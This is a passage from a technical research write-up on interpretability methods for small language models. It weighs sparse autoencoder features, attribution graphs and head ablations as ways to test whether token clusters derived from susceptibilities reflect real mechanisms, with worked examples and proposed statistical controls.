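The 251 unmatched clusters may still be real. For example, a real cluster of "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject could fail the test if the autoencoder has a separate feature for each word, because none of these features would be active on 80% of the cluster.

The window could also hide a real pattern. It gives Pythia-70M at most 30 tokens of earlier text, which may leave out the information that defines a cluster, such as a bracket or tag opened 50 tokens earlier.

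The cut-off at 24 of 30 also adds some noise. A feature that is truly active on 75% of a cluster's tokens would pass about 35% of the time, and one that is active on 85% would fail about 15% of the time. Three clusters in the list have nearly the same description, an opening parenthesis after a function name in maths problems. Two of them match feature 834, and the third, number 81, has no match.

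Some of the unmatched clusters may be poor ones. Cluster 201 is described as "Not clear", and cluster 84 has no description. The match rule can't distinguish these from a good cluster whose feature the autoencoder missed. Most clusters of closing round and square brackets also lack a match, but for the reasons above this is weak evidence that no mechanism for them exists.

### How reliable are the features?

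Using autoencoder features to check the groups assumes that the features reflect what the network has learned and that a second autoencoder would find the same ones. Recent work has tested both assumptions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, and a judge model used the description to predict which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the judge scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. In a control where every occurrence of a token got a fresh random input vector, the scores fell to near chance.

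A transformer with random weights still gives each token the same input vector every time, which is enough to produce features for single tokens. Features from the random copies tended to be active on one or a few tokens, and they did not become more varied in later layers, as the trained models' features did. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high interpretability score does not prove learned computation, but they explicitly do not claim that features from trained models are meaningless. They also found a larger gap between trained and random models among the smaller models they tested, which include Pythia-70M, so their result weakens the cluster comparison less than their title suggests.

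A useful null test would be to repeat the matching with autoencoders trained on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights. Any cluster that still matched a feature would do so because of its tokens alone. The "and" clusters would probably still match. The more interesting question is whether the two kinds of opening parenthesis would still match separate features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left the network unchanged and froze either the autoencoder's encoder or its decoder at random values. The reconstructions were only modestly worse as replacements for the original activations. Classifiers that predicted labelled properties of the text from five features scored 3–8% below those using fully trained autoencoders. A variant that allowed slight adjustments to the decoder's directions closely matched the trained autoencoders and sometimes beat them. Good overall scores are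 therefore weak evidence that the network uses the individual directions.

Even when the network and the data stay the same, autoencoders can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, changing only the random starting weights. They paired features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder directions and between the decoder directions. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30% of their features.

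Some of the features that only one autoencoder found were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the second autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer, often non-English words. A cluster of legal abbreviations could therefore match a feature when the autoencoder is trained from one starting point and match none when it is trained from another. Paulo and Belrose describe the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and reject the idea of a single true list. They also found that ReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty on the size of the activations have more features in common with each other than autoencoders of the newer TopK type, which keep a fixed number of features active. The autoencoders in the cluster comparison use ReLU, so they may be among the more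 stable ones.

The disagreement is greater for some kinds of feature than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. These unstable features were largely for punctuation, formatting and word fragments. The word "substring" appears in the automatically written descriptions of 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

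These are the same kinds of token as the delimiter, formatting and word-part groups. If the pattern holds in Pythia, autoencoders are least reliable for checking the groups that most need it. The problem would be worse for the unmatched half of the clusters, where a feature might be missing only because of the starting weights. In the matched half, a match at least shows that one autoencoder found the feature.

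Gerasimov and colleagues also offer a partial defence. Individual unstable features rarely reappear, but together they span a region of the activations that does reappear from run to run. Each autoencoder seems to divide this region into different features. A real cluster could therefore correspond to a combination of directions and have no single matching feature in any one autoencoder. This supports comparing clusters with sets of features instead of single features. The unstable features also matter less to the network. Removing them changed the next-token loss only modestly, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often.

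It is also unclear whether features are more coherent than clusters. In one informal decoy test on Qwen2.5-7B, a judge model saw 20 text snippets from one group and 20 from a mixture of groups, and had to say which set belonged together. It was right about 97% of the time for clusters of activations and about 79% for autoencoder features. The comparison favoured the clusters, because the snippets came from the most typical 0.01% of a cluster's members but from the top half of a feature's. Clusters of susceptibility vectors might also do worse than clusters of activations. Still, the test removes any presumption that a group without a matching feature is less coherent than a feature.

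### A stricter test

A test of whether the model uses a feature to predict a group's tokens would need to look at the position before each token and intervene there. Gordon and colleagues found the matched features at the tokens themselves, and removing them there would not test this, because information in these models flows only forward through the text. Changing the activations at a parenthesis, for example, cannot affect the probability that the model gave to that parenthesis.

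The full test could run as follows.

1. Train several autoencoders on Pythia-14M itself, with different starting weights, and keep track of which features reappear.
2. Split each cluster's contexts in half. On the first half, look for a feature that is active at the position before y. Measure it on the second half, so that the search can't inflate the result.
3. Measure the same feature where the same token y appears in other roles. For function-call parentheses, the controls would include parentheses before multiple-choice options and in ordinary prose.
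4. Repeat the search on random groups with the same mix of next tokens as the real cluster. The share of these groups that find a match is the rate that the real clusters have to beat.
5. Remove the feature at the position before y and measure the loss on the group, on the controls and on ordinary text.

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing the activations with it raises the loss even with every feature intact. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of removing features by patching in reconstructions with those features masked. To test a single feature, one can compare the loss using the reconstruction with and without that feature, or keep the original activations and subtract only that feature's contribution. The comparison should also include random features that are active about as often and as strongly, because removing anything large from the residual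 stream is likely to raise the loss.

If removing the feature halves the probability of each function-call parenthesis, the loss on the group rises by 0.69, whatever the starting probabilities were. If the loss on other parentheses and on ordinary text barely changes, the feature carries information specific to the group that the model uses to predict it. A similar rise for every parenthesis would suggest that the feature is a general signal for the token, and it would not support the cluster's boundary.

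No rise would be harder to interpret. The model might have a second route to the same prediction, or it might spread the information over several features, as the work on unstable features suggests. Removing all the features active before the group's tokens would address the second possibility but not the first, which may require removing entire attention heads.

A clear positive result would show that the model needs a certain signal just before the group's tokens, but not which earlier tokens and components produce the signal or how later layers turn it into a prediction. Tracing those steps requires a graph of how features influence one another.

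## Can attribution graphs show how the model predicts a group's tokens?

An attribution graph traces how the tokens of one prompt lead, through intermediate features, to one predicted token. It ends at the position before that token, which the autoencoder comparison did not cover. If the graphs for a group's tokens contained the same features and connections, the model would probably predict those tokens by the same mechanism. However, the standard method has a large gap: it does not explain why each attention head draws on particular earlier tokens. For induction, the one group with a known circuit, selecting those tokens is most of the mechanism.

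### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It starts with the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), the sublayers that transform the activations at each position separately. Single MLP neurons, like single numbers in the residual stream, rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers train a transcoder, a sparse network that takes an MLP's input and imitates its output. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs its input, a transcoder can replace a step of the model's computation.

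In their cross-layer version, a feature takes its input from the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the MLP output at layer $\ell$. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token. When this transcoder replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts.

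The transcoder-based model approximates the original poorly, so it is corrected separately for each prompt. The correction adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt as error terms. It also freezes the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier position) and the normalisation factors that rescale the activations before each sublayer. The corrected model's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

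Freezing makes every direct interaction between features linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has strength $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times a fixed weight, and a target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature receives 2.0 × 0.75 = 1.5 from one feature, 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 from another and −0.3 from an error term, its input before the threshold is 1.7. The graph's last node is a logit, the score the model turns into the probability of a particular next token.

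The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by adding up each node's influence on the logit over all paths and keeping the nodes with the most influence. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand and label each group.

The pruned graph is a hypothesis, which they test by intervening in the original model. For example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". In the graph, features for each word lead to features that promote its first letter. Suppressing the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph. Across many pairs of features, the graph's influence score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the upstream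 feature changed the downstream one.

### Why a head attends where it does

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless". Their first example is induction. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model used that token instead of another. A graph for a closing bracket could likewise show that an earlier "(" raised the probability of ")" without showing how a head found the "(".

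Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of the gap. A head computes an attention score for each earlier position from the activations there and at the current position, and a softmax function turns the scores into proportions. If features with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$ make up the current position, and features with activations $b_j$ and directions $u_j$ make up the earlier one, the score is a sum over pairs:

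$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Sorting the pairs by size shows which features attracted the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads responded to names, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads used them to compute attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This result is much better evidence about the mechanism than the original edge.

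Kamath and colleagues use autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer instead of transcoders, so the contributions that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The scores at different positions compete in the softmax, and finding important competition still takes manual inspection. The scores also leave out positional information, which could matter for brackets if a head has to find the nearest open one. The problem remains open, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented in 2026, is still motivated by a lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token.

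### Comparing graphs across a group

An attribution graph describes one prediction, so testing a token group means building graphs for many of its members. For the cluster of opening parentheses after function names, one could build a graph for each of 30 members, each time tracing the logit of "(" at the function name. The controls would be graphs for 30 opening parentheses from other clusters, such as those before multiple-choice options.

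Each graph $g$ then reduces to a list of shares. The share $s_f(g)$ is feature $f$'s influence on the logit, summed over positions and divided by the influence of all nodes, including errors. The overlap of two graphs is

$$O(g,h) = \sum_f \min\{s_f(g),\, s_f(h)\}$$

where the sum covers features only. If one graph has shares of 0.5 for feature A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for errors, and another has 0.4 for A, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for errors, their overlap is 0.4. Replacing single features with connected pairs of features gives the same measure for paths.

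The test statistic is the mean overlap of the 435 pairs within the group minus the mean overlap of the 900 member-control pairs. Shuffling the member and control labels among the 60 graphs shows how large a difference would arise by chance.

The controls need to have the same next token because late features that promote "(" will appear in every graph for "(". They should also come from the same source where possible, because many of the maths questions follow templates, and two nearly identical prompts give nearly identical graphs whether or not they are in the same group. For the same reason, the comparison should skip pairs whose preceding text is almost the same.

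If the members overlapped clearly more with each other than with the controls, this would support the cluster's boundary. Similar overlap for both kinds of pair would suggest that the model has one general way of predicting "(". Low overlap everywhere would be harder to interpret. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. The twelve predictions might use different mechanisms, or the transcoder might have split one mechanism into many narrow features.

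Merging related features before measuring the overlap would help, provided the merging rule is fixed in advance. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically. Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping them automatically by decoder direction and by connections, but found no method that covered all their cases.

At least one paper has statistically compared whole sets of graphs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares graphs of correct answers with graphs of answers that are unfaithful to the documents a model was given. Graphs of correct answers tended to be deeper and better connected, and the paper trains a classifier on this difference. However, it compares the shapes of graphs, and two graphs can have the same shape without sharing any features.

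### An exact version for the small model

The 3-million-weight model in which Baker and colleagues first studied the labelled categories has no MLPs, so there is nothing for a transcoder to replace. Freezing attention and normalisation is enough to split each logit exactly. Let $T$ be the position before $y$, $e_s$ the input vector at position $s$, and $u_y$ the output vector of $y$. Let $A^{0h}_{ts}$ be the share of attention that head $h$ of the first layer gives to position $s$ when processing position $t$, and $W^{0h}$ the matrix that determines what the head moves. The second layer's heads have the same quantities with a 1 in place of the 0. Then

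$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{logit}(y) ={}& u_y^{\top} e_T + \sum_{h}\sum_{s} A^{0h}_{Ts}\, u_y^{\top} W^{0h} e_s + \sum_{k}\sum_{t} A^{1k}_{Tt}\, u_y^{\top} W^{1k} e_t \\
&+ \sum_{k,h}\sum_{t,s} A^{1k}_{Tt}\, A^{0h}_{ts}\, u_y^{\top} W^{1k} W^{0h} e_s
\end{aligned}$$

The formula omits the frozen normalisation factors, which multiply each term by a constant, and any fixed bias terms. It contains one direct path from the current token to the output, 16 paths through a single head, and 64 paths through a first-layer head then a second-layer head. These 81 paths sum to the logit with no error term.

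Take the text "f(x", where the next token is ")". To see how the model chooses the right kind of bracket, one can split the logit of ")" minus the logit of "]". With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, from "x" | | 0.20 |
| One second-layer head, from "(" | attention 0.6 × effect 4.0 | 2.40 |
| All other single-head paths | | 0.30 |
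| A first-layer head from "f" to "(", then the same second-layer head from "(" to "x" | attention 0.8 × 0.6 × effect 1.5 | 0.72 |
| All other two-head paths | | −0.12 |
| Total | | 3.50 |

A logit difference of 3.5 makes ")" about 33 times as probable as "]". In this example, most of the difference comes from one attention head that draws on the open bracket. A smaller part comes from the bracket following "f", the kind of context that separates clusters of parentheses in Pythia-14M.

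The attention of 0.6 still needs an explanation. The second-layer head computes its score from the activations at "x" and "(", and each of these is the sum of an input vector and the outputs of eight first-layer heads. The score before the softmax is therefore exactly a sum of 9 × 9 products. On an induction pattern, the copied token reaches the output through a second-layer head alone. First-layer heads 1 and 4, which Wang and colleagues list as the ones that record the previous token, contribute through that head's attention score. A decomposition into only the 81 paths to the output would therefore miss half of the known circuit.

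For this reason, induction could serve as a positive control. If the two decompositions together recovered the known heads on induction patterns, one could apply them with some confidence to the small model's delimiters, word parts and spacing tokens. The overlap measure would then use path contributions instead of features, and count two contributions as shared only if they have the same sign. The same 81 paths exist for every prompt, so the splitting problem from the "during" test does not arise. However, a path is a coarse unit because one head can do several jobs. To separate those jobs, the table would need a further split by source token.

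The decomposition also avoids the doubts about the sampler because it uses only the trained weights. Ideally, tokens with similar susceptibility vectors would also have similar path contributions. If they did not, the vectors would be grouping tokens by something other than the paths the intact model uses to predict them.

### Circuits for groups found without labels

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) is the closest precedent for finding the circuits behind susceptibility groups. It describes automatically building a circuit for each of thousands of groups that an algorithm had found without labels. The clustering method, by Michaud and colleagues (2023), groups predictions by their gradients, which show how the loss on a token would change with a small change in each weight. Like susceptibilities, gradients describe a token through the model's weights rather than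 its activations.

Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They treat each feature, and each autoencoder's reconstruction error, as a node. A node's importance is how much the model's prediction changes when they set the node's activation to zero, or to its value on a contrasting input where one exists. Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimate it from gradients at ten points between the original and replacement values. For ordinary text, they add up each node's effects over all positions, average over the examples and keep the nodes above a threshold. They filter the edges in a similar way.

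Averaging the attribution graphs of a group's tokens produces one circuit, which is easier to read than 30 separate graphs. But averaging produces a circuit even for an arbitrary group. If half of a group relied on one feature and the other half on a second feature, the average would contain both, and no member would use the whole circuit. A circuit is evidence for a group only if it also works on members not used to find it and works less well on matched tokens outside the group.

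The measure that Marks and colleagues use for this is faithfulness. They run the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by its average value, and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right token, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every node averaged out. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ablate only the circuit, which should bring the score of what remains close to 0.

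They tested the measure on subject–verb agreement, where the right answer is known. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on held-out sentences, and removing a few features destroyed that performance. Crowdworkers rated features in the circuits as easier to interpret than random features. But the 86-node circuit they interpreted in detail had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounted for about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reasonably concludes that the readable part of such a circuit depends on a part that nobody has interpreted.

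The same experiment included a small version of the overlap test. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause shared many nodes with the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". It shared fewer with the circuits for simple sentences and for verbs inside the relative clause. The four grammatical categories therefore did not each have a separate mechanism, and labelled categories such as "delimiter" might not either.

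Newer work could make the search easier. When Marks and colleagues built circuits from neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the neurons' activations inside the MLP instead of the MLP's output, and a better estimate of each neuron's effect. On the same sentences, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect scores in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. The paper reports similar results without contrasting pairs of sentences, which matters because most members of a token group have no natural contrast. Using neurons in Pythia-14M, which has MLPs, would avoid training transcoders and the error terms that come with them. These experiments don't test whether individual neurons are as informative in such a small model.

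### A test on a known mechanism

Testing the transcoder method on a known circuit gives a better idea of how much to expect from it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (June 2025) does this for a task in GPT-2 Small. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and a sensible next token is a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that particular MLP neurons make later years more likely and earlier ones less likely.

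Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which gave the right token 59% of the time. Its researchers built a graph for this one prompt and took the 16 strongest features for each of the ten most likely outputs. They then measured how much these features contribute to every possible end year, for about 100 start years.

The match was partial. The most influential features do promote larger numbers, but several depend much less on the start year than the neurons do. The strongest feature for the answer 18 promotes 62 even when the war starts in 1790. Another contributes only when the start year is 11, which looks more like a lookup than a comparison. One promotes small numbers, which works against the task, and another promotes even numbers after odd ones. The text that most activated a feature often suggested a different role than its measured contributions did.

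Goodfire suggests that the distracting features may come from using a single prompt, and that combining scores over many prompts might remove them. A token group supplies many prompts, so graphs built from a whole group could do better. The task was also favourable, because most of the computation takes place in the MLPs, which transcoders imitate. Predictions that depend on finding an earlier bracket are likely to be harder.

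### How much can a graph be trusted?

Transcoders learn to match the MLPs' outputs, but they can compute them differently from the MLPs. In the model Ameisen and colleagues studied, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a seven-step chain when each layer had its own transcoder. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into first-layer features. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model also builds up the signal step by step, the graph leaves out those steps.

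*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented in 2026, shows the problem in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations with the same output. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, because skipping the intermediate steps leaves fewer features active. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different interpretations of the same behaviour in real language models. The tokens in a group could therefore appear to share a direct route from the context to the token when the model uses several different, longer routes.

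The usual quality scores do not detect when a transcoder has replaced a long computation with a shortcut. Such a transcoder could still score well, since its shortcut consists of features. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features and not error nodes. The completeness score also gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly features. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement, against 0.37 for per-layer transcoders, and 0.80 on completeness, against 0.78. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves both scores by dividing a fixed number of active features among layers, though only by 0.04 and 0.008 over a layer-by-layer allocation, on 100 prompts.

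Interventions are a better check, but their effects in the corrected replacement model differ from those in the original. One layer after a change to the activations, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried a range of layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed, so the changes could not affect where heads attended.

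Much of the interpretation depends on judgement, because researchers choose the pruning threshold, how to group and label features, and which part of the graph to present. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because these often leave out necessary but uninteresting features. Labels can also easily be wrong. When studying addition, they could check when each feature was active on every two-digit problem, and they found that a feature they had labelled as a sum ending in 5 actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

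Someone who already knows that a cluster consists of function-call parentheses will easily find a feature that looks like "function call" in its graphs. Choosing the overlap measure, the controls and the merging rule before building any graph would leave much less room for this bias. A second researcher could also label the features without knowing which graphs belong to the group. Researchers could then ablate the specific features or paths that the members share, testing both new members and controls and allowing attention patterns to change.

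## How would ablation and patching test a group that has no circuit?

Researchers can run ablation and patching on a whole token group without building graphs, but they need to know which heads to intervene on. The known circuit identifies those heads for induction, whereas for delimiters, word parts or formatting tokens, researchers have to choose them using the group's susceptibility vectors. If those vectors reflect a mechanism, ablating the chosen heads should worsen the group's predictions more than similar predictions outside the group. The 3-million-weight model is the natural place to try this because it has only 16 heads and no MLPs.

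### From a vector to a prediction

As in the autoencoder test, the prediction comes from the first half of the group's members and is tested on the second half, with tokens from the same document kept in the same half.

Averaging the first half's vectors gives one number per head. In the small model these averages mostly reflect the response that all heads share, so the largest raw values say little about the group. A better ranking rescales each head's susceptibilities to the same spread, averages them over the group and subtracts the mean across heads. With invented numbers for four heads:

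| Head | Group average | After subtracting the mean across heads |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| C | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| D | −0.6 | +0.5 |

Head C has by far the most negative value, which indicates expression. Removing C should therefore raise the loss more on the group than on comparable tokens.

The positive end of the ranking gives a second, weaker prediction. If head D suppresses the group, removing it should lower the group's loss. A drop would be notable, because damaging a network usually raises its losses. If the loss doesn't drop, that means little, since a head that doesn't affect the group also has a positive susceptibility.

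Researchers should write down the predicted heads, the direction of each effect and the controls before they ablate anything. They should also redraw the first half many times to see whether the ranking of heads holds. If the third-ranked head keeps changing, it is better to commit to the top two.

Heads that score highly on a correlational measure can have no effect on a model's performance. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) describes such a case in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. Disrupting the attention of the heads that best recovered known regulatory links between genes left the model's score for predicting gene perturbations unchanged at about 0.704. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically clear drop.

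### Do susceptibilities agree with ablation?

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation in the small model, using head 0 of the first layer and head 2 of the second (counting heads from zero). They sampled tokens from GitHub code and from program-generated maths questions. For each token, they computed its susceptibility for each head and the change in its loss when they set that head's output to zero. If the two measured the same thing, they would have a strong negative correlation, because negative susceptibility indicates expression and removing a helpful head raises the loss. The correlation was negligible for both heads on both sources. Susceptibilities were also nearly uncorrelated with the tokens' ordinary loss.

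For example, in a legal text, repeated sequences stand out in the positive susceptibilities of head 4 in the second layer, but no such pattern is visible in the ablation effects or the losses.

Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities carry information that the other two measures lack. That is plausible, because the methods disturb the network in such different ways. But the result could also mean that ablation can't directly confirm a role inferred from a susceptibility. If a head has a strongly negative susceptibility for a token, but removing the head makes no difference to that token, ablation can't show whether the head has a subtle role or none.

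The comparison is too narrow to settle this. It covers two of the 16 heads, and neither belongs to the induction circuit or to the heads that earlier ablations linked to closing brackets. It uses raw susceptibilities, which the shared response dominates. It also compares many tokens for one head, whereas the prediction above compares heads for one group. Averaging over hundreds of tokens could reveal an agreement that is obscured by noise in single values. Repeating the comparison with all 16 heads, the corrected vectors and group averages would take little compute and should come before any test of a new group.

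There is some evidence that a measure based on the weights can agree with ablation across components. Ji and colleagues ranked the 144 heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B by a learning coefficient, which they estimated by sampling weights near the trained ones. The correlation between this ranking and a ranking by the effect of zero ablation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. A learning coefficient is not a susceptibility, but the drop is a good reason to test groups on their real members instead of on artificial prompts.

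### What to put in a head's place

A head's output at a given position on input $x$ is its average over ordinary text, $\mu$, plus a deviation $\delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$, so it removes only the deviation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain why a large zero-ablation effect shows that the model depends on the head's whole output, but not that it depends on the part that varies with the input. Resampling replaces the output with the head's output on another, randomly chosen text. This keeps the output realistic but adds an irrelevant deviation.

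Suppose that a head adds 3.0 to the logit of ")" on the group's tokens, 0.9 on the controls and 1.0 on average over ordinary text. The ablations then change the logit as follows:

| Replacement | Group | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| Mean | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Resampled | −2.0 on average, with scatter | +0.1 on average, with scatter |

Zero ablation makes the head look somewhat important everywhere, while mean ablation isolates the head's effect on the group. The variation from resampling tends to raise the loss by itself, so each test needs several draws.

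The average must come from ordinary text. An average over the group's own members would preserve whatever the head writes for all of them, which may be the mechanism under test. Ji and colleagues construct a similar case, in which a component writes one signal that depends only on position and another that depends on context. On artificial text where the context signal is absent, replacing the component's output with its average at each position has no effect, even though the component matters on richer text.

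Zero and mean ablation gave similar results in several recent experiments. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zero ablation lowered performance by 40.6% and mean ablation by 36.3%, each with a spread of about six points. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also reached the same conclusions with both methods. Those effects were large, whereas removing one head might change the loss on a token group by only a few hundredths of a nat, so the choice of method could matter more. If a group responds only to zero ablation, it probably depends on the head's constant output, which would not be evidence of a mechanism specific to the group.

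A programming error can matter far more than the choice of replacement value. A layer computes its heads separately, joins their results side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them. Huang (2026), *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of one whole head. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The fix is to zero the head's slice before the output matrix, then check that the other heads' slices are unchanged.

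### Measuring the damage

The test should measure the loss on each token, not whether the model's top guess is right. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right, so ablating a head could lower the model's confidence considerably without changing many answers. On an arithmetic task it got none right, so accuracy could not fall.

Loss has a complication of its own, because the same internal damage costs different tokens different amounts. If an ablation lowers the logit of the right token by 1 and leaves the others alone, the rise in loss depends on the starting probability:

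| Starting probability | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |

A group of hard tokens would therefore seem to depend more on every head than a group of easy ones. To avoid this, each held-out member needs a control with a similar starting loss. As in the comparison of attribution graphs, the control should also come from the same kind of document and have the same next token, which matches the token's overall frequency.

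Clusters usually allow such controls because the same token often appears in other clusters, but the delimiter and formatting categories don't. Every ")" counts as a delimiter, for example, so none is left over to act as a control. Researchers would have to use other tokens with similar frequencies and losses, and they couldn't then distinguish a mechanism for brackets from some peculiarity of those few strings.

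Let $\Delta_h(G)$ be the average rise in loss on the held-out members $G$ when head $h$ is absent, and $\Delta_h(M)$ the same average on the matched controls $M$. The quantity to test is the excess damage

$$E_h = \Delta_h(G) - \Delta_h(M).$$

This is also the closest counterpart to a susceptibility, which compares a token with the average token.

### The odds of a lucky guess

There are 560 ways to choose three heads from 16, so a random guess would pick the three with the largest values of $E_h$ with probability 1/560, or 0.18%. With eight groups to test, the simplest correction multiplies this probability by eight, to about 1.4%. An exact match between the predicted three heads and the top three in one of the eight groups would therefore be fairly good evidence.

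Near misses are much weaker evidence. A random guess includes at least two of the right three heads with probability 40/560, or 7.1%, and the chance of at least one such result over eight groups is about 45%. If the susceptibilities already identify the right layers, say one head in the first and two in the second, only 8 × 28 = 224 choices remain, and the corrected probability of guessing all three heads rises to 3.6%.

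The calculation looks worse for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues computed 32 susceptibilities per token, which allow 4,960 choices of three components, but they also found 510 clusters. If someone tested them all, the probability of an exact match by chance on one cluster, corrected for the 510 tests, would be about 10%. Naming four components instead of three would bring it back down to 1.4%.

Besides luck, a false success can come from heads that matter for nearly all of the model's predictions. A ranking that always put those heads first could be right for all eight groups and show nothing about any of them. Subtracting the damage to the controls removes much of this effect. Swapping the predicted heads between groups provides a further check. If the heads predicted for word parts account for the damage to delimiters as well as the heads predicted for delimiters do, the vectors have identified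 generally important heads.

### Specificity

Li and Subramani show how common this problem is. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights. For most tasks, removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. They also compared the accuracy a task lost without its own circuit with the accuracy it lost without the other tasks' circuits. The gap was only 0.7 percentage points for circuits from one discovery method and 5.4 points for circuits from another.

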